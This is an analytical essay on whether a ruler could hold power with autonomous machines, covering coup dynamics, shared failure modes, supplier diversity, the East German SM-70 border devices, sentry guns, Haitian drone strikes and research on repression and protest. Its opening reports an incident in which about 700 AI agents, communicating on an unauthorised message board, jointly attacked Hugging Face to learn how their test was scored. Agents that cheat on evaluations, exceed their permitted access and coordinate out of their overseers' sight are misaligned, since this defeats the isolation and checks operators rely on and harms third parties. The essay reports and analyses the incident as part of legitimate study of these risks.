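While the robotaxis failed by standing still, a large group of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, took part in an attack in July 2026 that nobody had ordered. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of them on a difficult cybersecurity test and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 went on to join the attack, which targeted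 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

Many of the agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. They looked for ways to cheat, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. In their written reasoning, they acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they also showed a general inclination to help their "peers". Wijk and colleagues examined 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack and found that over 90 per cent quickly joined in. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and the group developed what Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*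 (2026) called a sprawling hierarchy.

A ruler would have good reason to be alarmed that the isolation failed, the agents recruited one another, and almost all of those already in contact did the same forbidden thing. Mutinies can spread in a similar way, when soldiers talk and find that others will join them. The agents also had more in common than soldiers do. In a summary of the full report, Greenblatt (2026) attributed only about 5 per cent of the activity to a second model, so most of it came from copies of a single model. An argument that persuades one copy to disobey may well persuade the others.

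But the agents used forbidden means to get a passing score, whereas soldiers who won't fire on a crowd are refusing an order they object to. Greenblatt noted that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The 1,200 were also a small part of the tens of thousands that OpenAI ran, and the figure of 90 per cent covers only agents that had already spent hours on a board largely devoted to cheating. It should not be used to estimate how many police robots would join a mutiny.

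Wijk and colleagues had only six days at OpenAI to investigate, could not run the main model themselves, and relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents to read the transcripts. OpenAI could also redact the report. The number of agents on the board is therefore more certain than their motives.

The incident undermines the assumption that separate machines fail independently. Police robots would be harder to isolate than OpenAI's agents, because units working on the same street have to exchange positions and warnings. If the ruler cut those links to stop a mutiny from spreading, his machines would also lose much of their ability to work together.

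### Could a tenth of the force be enough?

A ruler might not need most of his machines to work. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report on coups, explains why in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. He starts from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that a military coup depends on what soldiers expect one another to do. Soldiers don't want to fight their own side, so they tend to join whoever seems likely to win. The plotters seize a radio station and some important buildings, announce that the army supports them, and hope nobody contradicts them.

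Davidson thinks a tenth of an army could succeed in this way even if most of the rest preferred the old government. Officers who oppose the coup can't safely find out how many colleagues agree with them, and each one's silence makes the coup look more popular. If two thirds of the army knew they were all on the government's side, a plotter with the remaining third would lose.

He then applies the argument to machines. He says it would be enough if 10 per cent were secretly loyal to the plotter and the other 90 per cent were designed to "defer to inaction" in a constitutional crisis. The plotter would not have to fool the 90 per cent, because they would already be designed not to intervene.

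The figure of one tenth is an illustration, and nobody has measured such a threshold. It leaves out human guards and police, who might fight back. The loyal tenth must also work at the decisive moment. If its machines share a fault that stops them all 5 per cent of the time, the coup has at least a 5 per cent chance of failing, however many machines there are.

If Davidson is right, though, each machine can be very unreliable. A ruler who needs 100 of his 1,000 machines could manage even if each worked only 13 per cent of the time, provided that failures are independent and the failed machines do nothing. He would have 130 working machines on average, and at least 100 in more than 99 per cent of crises.

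The answer changes when failed machines fight the ruler. In the table, his margin is the number of machines that obey him minus the number that fight him.

| Machines that obey | Margin if the rest do nothing | Margin if the rest fight him |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 130 | −740 |
| 500 | 500 | 0 |
| 550 | 550 | 100 |
| 950 | 950 | 900 |

If a ruler has 1,000 machines and needs a margin of 100, 10 per cent must obey if the rest are idle, but 55 per cent must obey if the rest are hostile. Subtracting one loyal machine for each hostile one is crude, since a few hostile machines inside the palace could do more damage than hundreds in a distant depot. Still, a ruler with 950 loyal machines could probably survive 50 scattered hostile ones.

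He could not survive a shared fault that turned all 1,000 machines against him. If this happened in 5 per cent of crises, he would again have a 64 per cent chance of at least one such disaster in 20 crises. Reducing that chance to 5 per cent would mean limiting the fault to about one crisis in 400 at most. To be 95 per cent confident of that, he would need nearly 1,200 realistic trials without a failure. He can tolerate machines that usually do nothing, but he can accept very little risk that they will all start working for someone else.

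Hostile failures would be less dangerous if people could turn them into idle ones by shutting the machines down. Forethought suggests a remote off-switch that people control and that does not depend on what a neural network has learned. The switch is meant to stop a coup, but a ruler might want one for his own protection. All his machines would then share another point of failure, because anyone who captured the switch could stop the whole force. The switch would also be useless if the mutineers could jam its signal.

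### Holding the streets

A coup plotter may need to control only a few buildings for a few hours, while a ruler facing mass protest may have to control much of a city for weeks. With 100 working machines, a plotter could send 25 each to parliament, the state broadcaster, the defence ministry and the palace. If it takes ten machines to hold a road junction, a ruler with the same 100 could hold ten junctions, and the crowd could use others. Holding 60 junctions would take 600 machines at once. If each machine spent two thirds of its time charging or under repair, the ruler would need 1,800, so a force of 1,000 would be too small even if it never failed.

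China's leaders already held power in 1989, yet they mobilised far more troops to retake the centre of one city than the few battalions used in a coup. They did so partly because they feared a split in the army, so clearing the streets alone might have taken fewer troops.

During a coup, a unit that stays in its barracks helps the plotter because it appears to accept the new government, but a machine that stands still while protesters walk past it makes the ruler look weak. People who had stayed at home may then decide that it is safe to come out, and the expectations that let a tenth of an army win a coup could hurt the ruler. A long confrontation also leaves time for shared problems that a short coup might avoid, such as the flat batteries on 4 July.

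Davidson thinks a robot army would help against protesters. He told AXRP that a president could order drones to clear a protest and make people go home, probably without shooting everyone. A small force might manage this for as long as people expected it to win, but they could stop expecting that the first time its machines failed in public.

Taking power is also easier than governing. Davidson mentions a coup in Ghana after which widespread discontent returned the country to more democratic rule. He expects sufficiently powerful AI to weaken this constraint, because a ruler could replace people who refused to cooperate. The machines would then have to do far more than occupy a radio station, and keep doing it. The one-tenth argument gives no reason to think that a tenth of the machines would be enough for that.

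### Buying from several suppliers

The obvious way to protect against a shared fault is to buy machines with less in common. Suppose the ruler buys 250 of his 1,000 machines from each of four suppliers. Each supplier's software has its own fault, which stops all of that supplier's machines in 5 per cent of crises, and the four faults are independent.

| | One supplier | Four suppliers |
|---|---|---|
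| Average number of machines that act | 950 | 950 |
| Chance that none acts | 1 in 20 | 1 in 160,000 |
| Chance that at least half fail | 1 in 20 | about 1 in 70 |
| Chance that at least a quarter fail | 1 in 20 | almost 1 in 5 |

The ruler has replaced a rare disaster with smaller, more frequent failures. This leaves him much better off if the failed machines do nothing. If they turn against him, he will face an armed revolt by at least a quarter of his force in almost one in five crises, though he will usually have the other three quarters to put it down.

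The figure of one in 160,000 is far too optimistic, because the suppliers will not be fully independent. They may use the same maps, radio network or AI model. If something they all shared accounted for even one of the five percentage points, the chance of total failure would rise to at least one in 100. Forethought warns that having several manufacturers offers little protection if they all depend on AI from one project, so it wants several AI projects involved as well. In a small example of such dependence, the military language model refused as often as the OpenAI model it was adapted from. Robots from two suppliers could likewise refuse the same orders if they relied on the same AI model.

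Forethought recommends using several suppliers mainly to prevent any one of them from staging a coup. Davidson told AXRP that he knew of no case in which weapons manufacturers had staged a coup. He said they would have needed soldiers to use the weapons, and several companies would have had to conspire. Autonomous weapons remove the need for soldiers, so the number of suppliers matters more.

But this protection is hard to reconcile with his one-tenth argument. Each of the four suppliers makes a quarter of the force, and he thinks a plotter might need only a tenth if the rest did nothing. The ruler would need at least 11 equal suppliers to keep each below a tenth. Alternatively, the ruler could design the other machines to resist a rebellious supplier's machines. They would then have to recognise a rebellion, which raises all the difficulties of conflicting orders, and a mistake could make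 loyal machines attack one another.

Using several suppliers also makes it harder for the ruler to control everything himself. Each supplier has its own engineers, who understand the machines better than he does and can change how they behave. Their systems may respond differently to the same vague order, so that one supplier's robots clear a street while another's wait at the corner. The ruler could force all the suppliers to use one command system, but that would restore a shared point of failure.

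For everyone else, the main appeal is that the ruler loses personal control. Forethought would divide command as well as production. Different officers could command different groups of weapons, or several people might have to approve an order before a large group acted on it, with more approvals for bigger changes of objective. Under the second arrangement, a judge might also be able to veto unlawful orders. Such a force would be less vulnerable to a single stolen password or mistaken command. Several people would also have the chance to refuse an order, as Xu did in 1989, so a ruler who bought machines to prevent such refusals would have little reason to agree to divided command.

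## Machines that enforce without judgement

Most of the difficulties so far come from requiring machines to interpret orders, people or one another. If a ruler declares a place forbidden and doesn't mind who dies there, the machine only has to detect whether anyone is present.

A rule like this removes most of the six tasks of crowd policing. The machine must still find people, but it doesn't have to tell a threat from a bystander or read anyone's intentions, because everyone in the area is a target. It doesn't choose how much force to use, because it has only one level. It can ignore surrender, because a person who surrenders is still in the forbidden area. It stops when it no longer detects anybody.

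The computer scientist Stuart Russell, a longtime campaigner for a ban on autonomous weapons, makes a related argument about war in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. He writes that a self-driving car must not make mistakes, but a weapon that works 80 per cent of the time is adequate by military standards, and an army can send three instead of one. If the failures are independent, at least one of the three will work 99.2 per cent of the time (1 − 0.2³). Russell thinks both sides of the debate have paid too much attention to targeting accuracy. He worries more about scale, because one person could release a million weapons at once if nobody has to supervise each one. That person might order them to kill every male between 12 and 60 in a city, and would probably tolerate many errors about age.

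He had in mind weapons that fail by missing. Sending three doesn't help if all three share a fault, and if they fail by hitting the ruler's own police, three do more harm than one. Still, simple devices have advantages for a nervous ruler. A tripwire can't refuse an order or recognise that somebody is testing it, and protesters can't persuade it. East Germany relied on such devices for more than ten years.

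### The automatic guns on the inner German border

East Germany fortified its border with West Germany mainly to keep its own citizens in. According to Seewald's *Völkerrecht und DDR-Grenzregime*, the commander of the border troops, Erich Peter, ordered trials of a new device called the SM-70 on 9 October 1970, to begin the following January. Soldiers mounted it on the eastern side of the border fence. Climbing or cutting the fence was likely to disturb a wire, which made the device fire metal fragments along the fence. The SM-70 was a mine, though many people in the West believed it was a gun that aimed itself, and it could detect only a disturbance of the wire.

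Chronik der Mauer, a historical website about the Berlin Wall, puts the number of devices at about 60,000. BAOR Locations' *Inner German Border* puts it at about 37,200 in 1983, along 385 of the border's 1,393 kilometres, or roughly one every ten metres. The higher figure may include devices that soldiers had replaced or removed.

False alarms were common. Deer, strong wind, snow and falling branches set the devices off, as did birds until the designers added extra wires to keep them away. When a deer was killed, the state had to pay for little more than a replacement device. The army inferred from animals' wounds that a person would be killed or too badly hurt to get over the fence, according to a trial report from August 1970 quoted in *Als Zäune und Mauern Deutsche trennten* (Freesemann, 2014).

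The SM-70's human casualties are harder to separate from those of buried mines. *Die Todesopfer an Mauer und Grenze* (Hertle and Sälter) reports figures from Berlin prosecutors, who counted only killings they could prove. From August 1961, when the Wall went up, border guards killed 136 people by shooting or other violence, while buried mines and SM-70s together killed 33. Mines also injured 253 people, 101 of whom were East German border guards. Some of those guards were probably laying or clearing buried mines at the time, so the figure doesn't measure how often SM-70s hit guards. But two in five is a very high proportion for a strip of land that almost nobody except guards was allowed to enter. *Verwundet geborgen* (Schmole, 2015) explains that nobody has established the total number of people wounded at the border. One of them, Holger Weck, testified that the automatic guns nearly killed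 him and that he then lay there for an hour and a half before anyone took him to hospital.

West Germany's foreign minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, told his diplomats in July 1976 that the SM-70 devices went further than the order to shoot refugees. He said that someone who met a patrol could at least give up the attempt to escape, but the SM-70 left no chance to do so.

An East German analysis from about 1980 called the SM-70 the most effective part of the barrier in peacetime, but it never worked alone. Hertle and Sälter cite the military principle that a barrier is fully effective only when guards and gunfire back it up, and the casualty figures suggest that East Germany followed this principle. When an SM-70 fired, a panel showed the guards where, but they had to switch off that section before they could enter safely.

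The devices also needed human guards, although they were meant to do the work of guards. In March 1976 Michael Gartenschläger, a former East German prisoner who lived in the West, deliberately set one off from a safe distance. According to Stasi-Mediathek's *Information zum Diebstahl von 2 Schützenminen vom Typ SM 70*, neither side realised at first what had happened. Within days he had taken another off the fence to prove that the devices existed, which East Germany denied, and he later took one more. When he came back on 30 April, a secret police unit was waiting and shot him dead.

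East Germany's leader, Erich Honecker, announced on 5 October 1983 that the country would remove its SM-70 devices, and soldiers had taken down the last of them by the end of 1984. Chronik der Mauer attributes the decision to a UN convention, binding on East Germany from December 1983, that prohibited using mines and similar devices against civilians. A loan of one billion marks may also have helped. West Germany had guaranteed it in June 1983, and Chronik der Mauer records that the two sides linked it to humanitarian concessions only in verbal agreements. Freesemann adds that East Germany could give up the devices because it had built a better obstacle. None of these explanations involves the devices failing to stop people.

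The better obstacle was a second fence about 500 metres further inland, which raised an alarm for the guards to respond to. It reacted to the slightest vibration. Guards spent hours searching for intruders who weren't there, and word spread that the alarm was often switched off in extreme weather. In the autumn of 1986, a young man from East Berlin waited for a night of very bad weather and got over four fences unnoticed. Even a machine that only has to detect people must be able to tell them from a storm, or its operators may have switched it off when someone arrives.

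### Sentry guns in Korea and around Gaza

The demilitarised zone between North and South Korea is about four kilometres wide, and hardly anyone is allowed into it, so it would seem ideal for a machine that fires at everyone. In 2010 South Korea tested an armed sentry robot there, Samsung's SGR-A1, which detected people by their heat and movement. Press reports differed on whether it could fire by itself, but Samsung maintained that a person had to authorise each shot.

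Another South Korean manufacturer, DoDAAM, was more open about the choice. One of its engineers told the BBC in 2015 that the original version of its Super aEgis II gun turret could fire automatically, but all its customers had asked for safeguards because they worried it might make a mistake. Most of these customers wanted to guard fixed sites such as air bases, where the crude rule is most likely to work.

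Some people who enter a forbidden area are welcome. In October 2012 a North Korean soldier who wanted to defect climbed the border fences and knocked on the door of a South Korean barracks. The guards hadn't noticed him until then. If an automatic gun had detected him, it would have killed a man whom South Korea was glad to receive.

Israel began installing remotely operated machine guns along the Gaza fence in about 2008. Soldiers in control rooms watched the cameras and fired once a commander had approved. In 2009 the army dropped leaflets warning Gazans to stay at least 300 metres from the fence, so an operator could treat anyone closer as suspicious. But people kept working on farmland in that strip, and although Israel had the technology to detect them, it left soldiers to decide whether to shoot.

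On 7 October 2023, Hamas used small drones to drop explosives on the guns, cameras and communications towers, and its fighters then broke through the fence in many places. The guns had a simple job, and anyone crossing that morning was plainly an enemy. They still failed because an attacker could disable the equipment they depended on all at once, and a simple rule that protects a ruler from errors of judgement does not prevent such common-cause failures.

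### Explosive drones in Haiti

Haiti comes closer to a ruler's problem, because its authorities are using force in a capital full of their own citizens. Armed gangs control most of Port-au-Prince, and since March 2025 a task force under the prime minister has attacked them with small drones that explode on impact. According to Il Post's *Come funziona la campagna con i droni esplosivi contro le gang* (2026), a company of foreign contractors carries out the campaign. People choose the targets and pilots steer the drones by video feed, so these are not autonomous weapons.

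In September 2025, drones aimed at a gang leader killed at least eight children in Cité Soleil, a poor district of Port-au-Prince. Human Rights Watch counted more than 1,200 deaths from drone strikes by late January 2026. About 60 of the dead reportedly did not belong to gangs, and 17 of those were children. Victims' relatives and gang members told Il Post that the drones had killed hundreds of civilians.

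Gang members have an interest in reporting a high number of bystander deaths, while the authorities would rather describe the dead as gangsters. Few outsiders can check, because police and journalists rarely get into the neighbourhoods where the drones strike. The true proportion of bystanders could therefore be well above the one in 20 that the lower count implies.

In one respect, the campaign is good evidence that crude force needs little judgement, because a government has kept using a weapon that kills bystanders for more than a year and a half. But it is poor evidence that machines could run the campaign. The pilots could see where they were flying and still killed children, so having a person at the controls did not limit the force to its targets. However, someone also had to choose the gang leader, find out where he was and keep the drones away from the police. A drone that destroys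 itself on arrival also cannot hold a street after killing people there.

### What the crudest rule still needs

Even a ruler who fires at everyone in a place must first keep his own people out of it. East Germany did this with permits, forced removals and closures. Freesemann describes a restricted zone about five kilometres deep where residents needed a stamp in their identity papers and outsiders needed a special pass. Officials forcibly moved people they thought unreliable out of the zone in 1952, and again after the Wall went up. They closed the inns, cinemas and guest houses in the 500 metres nearest the border. Only border troops on duty and workers with permits could enter the strip between the fence and the border itself.

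The SM-70 could operate without judgement because officials, policemen and informers had already screened people before they reached it, so anyone who touched the wire was almost certainly a refugee or a guard. The device could not distinguish between the two, so the guards had to know where it was and when it was switched off.

The ruler must also be able to move the forbidden area, because a crowd that machines drive out of one square will probably gather in another. The inner German border, by contrast, stayed in the same place for forty years. Each change has to reach every machine. If an order to reopen a road is sent to 1,000 machines and 1 per cent of them miss it, ten will go on shooting at people who are now allowed to use the road. This is a serious defect if the ruler wants the city's bus drivers back at work the next morning.

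The machines also have to stop when the ruler tells them to. They stop automatically when nobody is left, but to stop them while people are still there, an order has to reach them and be recognized as genuine. East Germany could switch off the devices on a section of its border fence by hand because they were fixed in place and a guard post was nearby. A drone over a city depends on a radio link, which the ruler's enemies can jam.

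Telling a mutinous unit from a loyal one is by far the hardest of these requirements, because a unit's location doesn't show whose side it is on. On 23 June 2023 the Wagner group, a Russian mercenary company that had fought for Russia in Ukraine, turned on the country's military leadership. By the next morning its fighters had seized a military headquarters in Rostov, and President Vladimir Putin was calling their revolt treason. Their column drove on towards Moscow, but that evening their leader, Yevgeny Prigozhin, made a deal and turned it round. Within about a day the same men in the same vehicles had gone from allies to traitors to people the Kremlin had agreed not to prosecute, and a machine guarding the road would have needed someone to update it at each step.

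That person could also be wrong. If China's leaders had ordered machines to attack the 38th Army as mutineers after Xu's refusal in 1989, they would have destroyed one of the units they later relied on most.

### A border strip and a working capital

East Germany's army never installed the SM-70 on the Berlin Wall, according to Stasi-Mediathek, and guards with rifles did the killing there. The prosecutors counted 86 deaths by gunfire or other violence in Berlin after August 1961 and none from mines. The leaders may have been reluctant to set off explosives in view of West Berlin, or to put them so close to houses. In either case, even a state willing to kill refugees automatically in the countryside preferred to use human guards in a city.

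| | Sealed border | Capital that must keep working |
|---|---|---|
| People allowed in the area | Guards and a few workers with permits | Most of the population |
| Forbidden area | The same for years | May change within hours |
| Typical false alarm | A deer or a storm | A nurse, an official or a policeman |
| Orders to stop | Rare | Likely whenever a crowd leaves or talks begin |
| Mutinous troops | Have to come to the fence | May already be guarding a ministry |

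A ruler could make the capital resemble the border by imposing a curfew. If he orders everyone indoors after dark, anyone in the street is breaking the rule, and the machines need only detect them. This would work best for a single night in one district.

A whole city can't stay indoors for long. Suppose, with invented figures, that it has three million people, and that 2 per cent of them must go out at night to run the hospitals, the power supply, the bakeries and the police. Those 60,000 people all need a pass that the machines can recognise. If each pass fails one night in 1,000, because its battery is flat or somebody forgot to register it, the machines will fire on about 60 essential workers every night. To bring this below one a night, passes must work more than 99.998 per cent of the time. The machines need no judgement, but the ruler depends on an almost perfect register and on clerks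 who decide who gets a pass. Protesters would also try hard to get passes.

The crude rule therefore suits small places that can stay closed, such as the grounds of a palace or an arsenal. It could still be useful in a coup, which can depend on a few buildings. Machines with no understanding of people might keep crowds out of the state broadcaster for a night if the plotters' men were safely inside and didn't need to leave.

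### Making people go home

In Davidson's example, a president orders drones to send protesters home. Davidson told AXRP that the president would want people to keep seeing his leadership as legitimate, and so would avoid showing more force than he needed. Such a president can't use the crudest rule, because he wants to clear the square but also wants most of the protesters to be alive and not too angry the next day.

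Clearing a square does not require full discrimination between individuals. The machine doesn't have to find out who threw a bottle or who organised the march. It only has to treat the crowd as a whole, which makes several of its tasks easier. A loudspeaker can give the warning, and a falling crowd density suggests that people are leaving.

A machine that orders a crowd to disperse must give people time to leave. Suppose 20,000 people are in a square whose exits let out 800 a minute. Even if everyone obeys at once, the last of them will leave after 25 minutes. A machine that waits ten minutes and then starts using gas will use it on 12,000 people who are all trying to obey. If one of two equal exits is blocked, clearing the square takes 50 minutes, and a machine that hasn't detected the blockage may classify the delay as defiance. Whoever sets the deadline has to know how many people the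 exits can let out, and somebody has to notice when that changes.

Mistakes of this kind can be deadly even when nobody fires a bullet. On 1 October 2022, police at the Kanjuruhan stadium in Indonesia fired tear gas after football fans ran onto the pitch. Spectators in the stands fled the gas towards narrow exits, and 135 people died, many of them in the crush. The human officers wanted people to go home, but they misjudged what the gas would do to a crowd with few ways out. A machine would have to judge that too.

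Israel has come closest to building machines for this middle course. In 2022 it installed remotely controlled turrets at two places in the West Bank, one of them overlooking a crowded refugee camp. The turrets fired tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets at protesters, with software helping to track targets. They kept soldiers out of range of stones, but the soldiers still had to judge whether a crowd was attacking or leaving, and decide when to fire.

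The middle course becomes much harder when people refuse to leave. Gas and noise may not move a determined crowd, and some people in it may be unable to walk. The president then has to choose between backing down, sending police to carry people away and ordering the machines to shoot. If he orders them to shoot only a few people, the machines must pick which ones, and everyone nearby will see whom they picked. If he leaves the choice to the machines, they must understand how much violence he is willing to be blamed for.

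## Whether indiscriminate force keeps a ruler in power

Even a president willing to take the blame for a massacre needs it to help them stay in power. The argument that crude force requires little judgement assumes that killing people without much regard for what they have done can achieve this. Many scholars of civil war think such killing usually makes a government's position worse.

In *The Logic of Violence*, Kalyvas explains why indiscriminate force might fail to keep a ruler in power. Discriminate force, which he calls selective violence, deters because anyone who refrains from the forbidden act is safe. Indiscriminate violence removes that reason to obey. In occupied Athens, German patrols more than once went to the place where a German soldier had died and shot the first fifty people who came down the street, whether or not they had followed German orders.

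Joining the other side may then be safer than staying neutral. A German report from the occupied Soviet Union said ordinary people believed that one side or the other would shoot them sooner or later if they stayed with the Germans, but that they would probably survive with the partisans. Members of the Polish resistance had better identity papers than other Poles, and comrades who would raise money to bribe officials if the Germans caught them. In his chapter *A Logic of Indiscriminate Violence*, Kalyvas quotes a Chechen fighter who said after a Russian atrocity, "I hadn't wanted to fight, they made me!"

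This reasoning only works if there is another side to join. Greek psychiatrists who studied Athens under the occupation found most people paralysed by the daily expectation of some unknown misfortune. Kalyvas accepts that random violence "may work for a dictator" whose victims have no way to react. He expects it to fail in civil wars, where people can defect to a rival, but he calls this a conjecture because there were no controlled comparisons of places with and without such violence when he wrote. Two later studies came close to making such comparisons.

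### Shelled villages and bombed hamlets

Armies tend to attack places where insurgents are already active, so when a village suffers many air strikes and many insurgent attacks, it is hard to know which caused which. Both studies avoided this problem by using cases in which chance partly determined the target.

Lyall (2009), in *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?*, examined 159 Russian artillery strikes on Chechen settlements between 2000 and 2005. Most came from a base whose gunners followed a doctrine of firing at random times. Most of the rest were accidents or were fired by drunk soldiers. Lyall paired each shelled village with an unshelled one that was similar in characteristics such as population, poverty, altitude and the number of recent insurgent attacks. He then compared the number of insurgent attacks in the 90 days before and after each strike. The average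 fell from 2.11 to 1.50 in the shelled villages, and from 2.15 to 2.05 in the others. The extra fall of 0.51 attacks in the shelled villages is about 24 per cent of their original level.

*Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (Dell and Querubin, 2017) found that bombing South Vietnamese hamlets strengthened the communist insurgency. An American computer combined the answers to 169 questions about each hamlet into a security score between 1 and 5, then rounded it to a whole number, which planners used when they allocated air strikes. Two hamlets that scored 2.49 and 2.51 were almost equally secure, but the first was rounded to 2 and the second to 3, and American aircraft were more likely to bomb the first. The study compared hamlets on either side of these cut-offs. Its figures describe the effect of going from no bombing to the average amount.

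| | Chechnya | South Vietnam |
|---|---|---|
| What chance decided | When the guns fired and whom they hit | Which way a score was rounded |
| Comparison | 159 pairs of villages | Hamlets just above and just below a cut-off |
| Insurgent attacks | 24 per cent fewer | Chance of an attack up 9 percentage points |
| Other effects | No sign that attacks moved to neighbouring villages | Chance of a local guerrilla squad up 27 points; chance that the local government collected taxes down 25 |

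Neither study has an obvious mistake that would explain the disagreement, and the two wars were very different. The Chechen strikes killed at least 265 people, fewer than two per strike. Russia had nearly 80,000 soldiers in a territory the size of New Jersey, and by 2005 the rebels were down to 500 to 750 active fighters, so villagers who joined them got little protection. In South Vietnam, the United States dropped about 500 pounds of explosives per inhabitant, and North Vietnam backed the insurgents. Indiscriminate violence therefore seems to have backfired where the rival was strong, as Kalyvas would expect, though two wars are too few to confirm this.

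Lyall also warns against drawing conclusions about the outcome of a war from 90-day periods. He looked for displaced attacks only within about five kilometres, so he would have missed revenge attacks further away.

The amount of violence may also matter. Inkstick's *A Desert Called Peace Part II* describes a study by Zhukov that followed Chechnya from May 2000 to March 2012 and checked the results against conflicts in 71 other countries. Governments were worst off when they used enough repression to anger people but too little to prevent the rebels from escalating. A ruler with unreliable machines could easily end up in that position. If a shared fault stopped his force after it had killed 200 people, he would face the anger without having regained control.

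Researchers have not settled whether indiscriminate violence generally works. *Killing Civilians in Civil War* lists studies supporting each view, and notes that no theory yet explains how the coercive effects of such violence could outweigh the harm it does to the side using it.

### From villages to a city square

A ruler who orders machines to shoot everyone in a square is using indiscriminate force, but people who stay at home are safe. Because they know how to survive, unlike the people walking down that street in Athens, they gain something by complying.

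Indiscriminate force deters people from protesting only if staying away keeps them safe. If drones also shoot at people in side streets, or at a woman coming home from work, staying away no longer guarantees safety. Even the crudest force must therefore be accurate enough for people to predict where it will strike. A sensor that cannot tell a protester from a nurse does little to weaken the deterrent if everyone knows which street to avoid, but a drone with a faulty map could strike elsewhere and ruin it.

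Unarmed protesters also have no rival army to flee to unless part of the ruler's own army becomes one, as happened in Syria in 2011, when deserters formed rebel units. If the ruler's forces were loyal machines, protesters would not have that refuge.

Studies of insurgent attacks also measure the wrong outcome for a ruler facing a crowd, because a protest movement can bring him down without attacking anyone. The civil war evidence gives some reason to think that killing unarmed people could frighten others off the streets for a while. Research on protest addresses more directly whether the ruler would still be in office a year later.

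### Soldiers who stop shooting

Backfire is repression that increases opposition to a ruler. The American theorist Gene Sharp thought unarmed movements could provoke it deliberately. Finlay, in *Deconstructing Nonviolence and the War-Machine*, discusses a version of Sharp's argument about a foreign occupier. An occupier who tolerates mass non-cooperation loses control of the country, but using violence to end it is expensive and may turn more people against him. Finlay points out that methods that can defeat a foreign army should also work against a country's own generals after a coup.

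In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to remove a government, end an occupation or win independence. The mainly nonviolent ones succeeded about twice as often as the violent ones. Chenoweth and Stephan attributed this largely to nonviolent campaigns drawing more people. Almost anyone can join a march, so a large unarmed crowd is likely to include soldiers' relatives and neighbours, whom soldiers are less willing to fire on. Campaigns were much more likely to win if members of the security forces defected.

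Killing protesters does not always backfire. Jonathan Sutton, Charles Butcher and Isak Svensson found in 2014 that it was more likely to do so when the protesters already had an organised campaign behind them. A movement with its own newspapers and meeting places can publicise a massacre and tell people what to do next. The sociologist Brian Martin has studied how officials try to prevent outrage, for example by hiding the killing, blaming the victims or frightening witnesses.

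Critics object to the optimistic figures on several grounds. Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley pointed out in 2018 that crowds in many supposedly nonviolent movements had rioted or thrown stones. If this violence helped the movements win, soldiers' sympathy for peaceful people explains less of their success. Movements that a government crushes in their first week may also be too small to enter the data, which would make repression look less effective than it is.

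The most important objection for a ruler considering machines is that soldiers may desert because he already looks likely to fall. In that case, preventing desertions might not save him. Rulers also seem to be getting better at surviving without machines. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that only about a third of nonviolent campaigns had succeeded since 2010.

### Massacres that failed and massacres that worked

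On 8 September 1978, the Shah of Iran's soldiers fired on a crowd in Jaleh Square in Tehran. Later research put the number killed that day at fewer than 100, although there were rumours of thousands at the time. Strikes spread that autumn, and oil workers cut production to a fraction of its normal level. The Shah left the country in January 1979, and in February the army declared itself neutral.

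Other rulers fell faster. Romanian forces began shooting protesters in Timișoara on 17 December 1989. Five days later the army changed sides, and on 25 December a firing squad shot Nicolae Ceaușescu. The UN's human rights office estimated that as many as 1,400 people died in the protests in Bangladesh in July and August 2024, most of them killed by the security forces. The prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, fled on 5 August after the army made clear that its soldiers would not shoot civilians to enforce her curfew.

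Burma's army killed protesters in 1988, hundreds by the government's count and thousands by most other estimates. It stayed united and ruled for more than two decades. China's leaders also stayed in power in 1989, although General Xu Qinxian refused to lead the 38th Army into Beijing. Bashar al-Assad's case is harder to classify. Enough of his soldiers stayed loyal after 2011 to keep him in power, with help from Iran and later Russia, but he had to fight a ruinous civil war, which he lost in December 2024.

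The conduct of the security forces is a better guide to which rulers stayed in power than the number of people killed. The Shah fell after killing far fewer people in Jaleh Square than Burma's generals killed in 1988, and the generals stayed in power. But these cases are well known and may not be representative, and the Shah would have been in serious trouble even with a loyal army because the oil workers were on strike.

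### Iran, January 2026

Iran's rulers faced another mass movement 47 years after the Shah left. It began in late December 2025 over economic grievances and turned against the Islamic Republic, with huge rallies on 8 January, according to AFP's *Rights group says confirmed Iran protest toll over 6,000* (2026). Amnesty International's *What happened at the protests in Iran* (2026) describes massacres by the Revolutionary Guards, their Basij battalions, the police and plain-clothes agents, mainly on 8 and 9 January. Amnesty considers January 2026 the deadliest period of repression in its decades of research on the country.

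Nobody has established how many people died. On 21 January, the government put the number at 3,117 and claimed that most were members of the security forces or bystanders killed by "rioters". Amnesty International's *Iran authorities unleash heavily militarized clampdown to hide protest massacres* (2026) records that Mai Sato, the UN special rapporteur on Iran, had said five days earlier that at least 5,000 people were dead. The US-based Human Rights Activists News Agency (HRANA) had confirmed more than 6,000 deaths by 27 January and was investigating over 17,000 more possible ones. By mid-February its count had reached 7,002. The highest claim came from Iran International, a television channel based abroad. Citing documents and unnamed sources, it said that security forces had killed more than 36,500 people in two days, according to Prothom Alo's version of the AFP report.

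The highest figure is nearly twelve times the lowest. *Deaths from Iran's crackdown on protests has surpassed 7,000, activists say* (2026) reports that AP could not check the toll independently, but that HRANA had been accurate in earlier unrest and the government had undercounted deaths before. HRANA's count of about 7,000 is therefore a reasonable minimum.

The killing cleared the streets for a while. The government had regained control by 19 January, but protests resumed in western Iran on 16 February and at universities on 21 February. A week later the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. The supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, lost power on the first day, and his son Mojtaba succeeded him in March. The crowds had not removed Khamenei, and the system he led was still in place in October.

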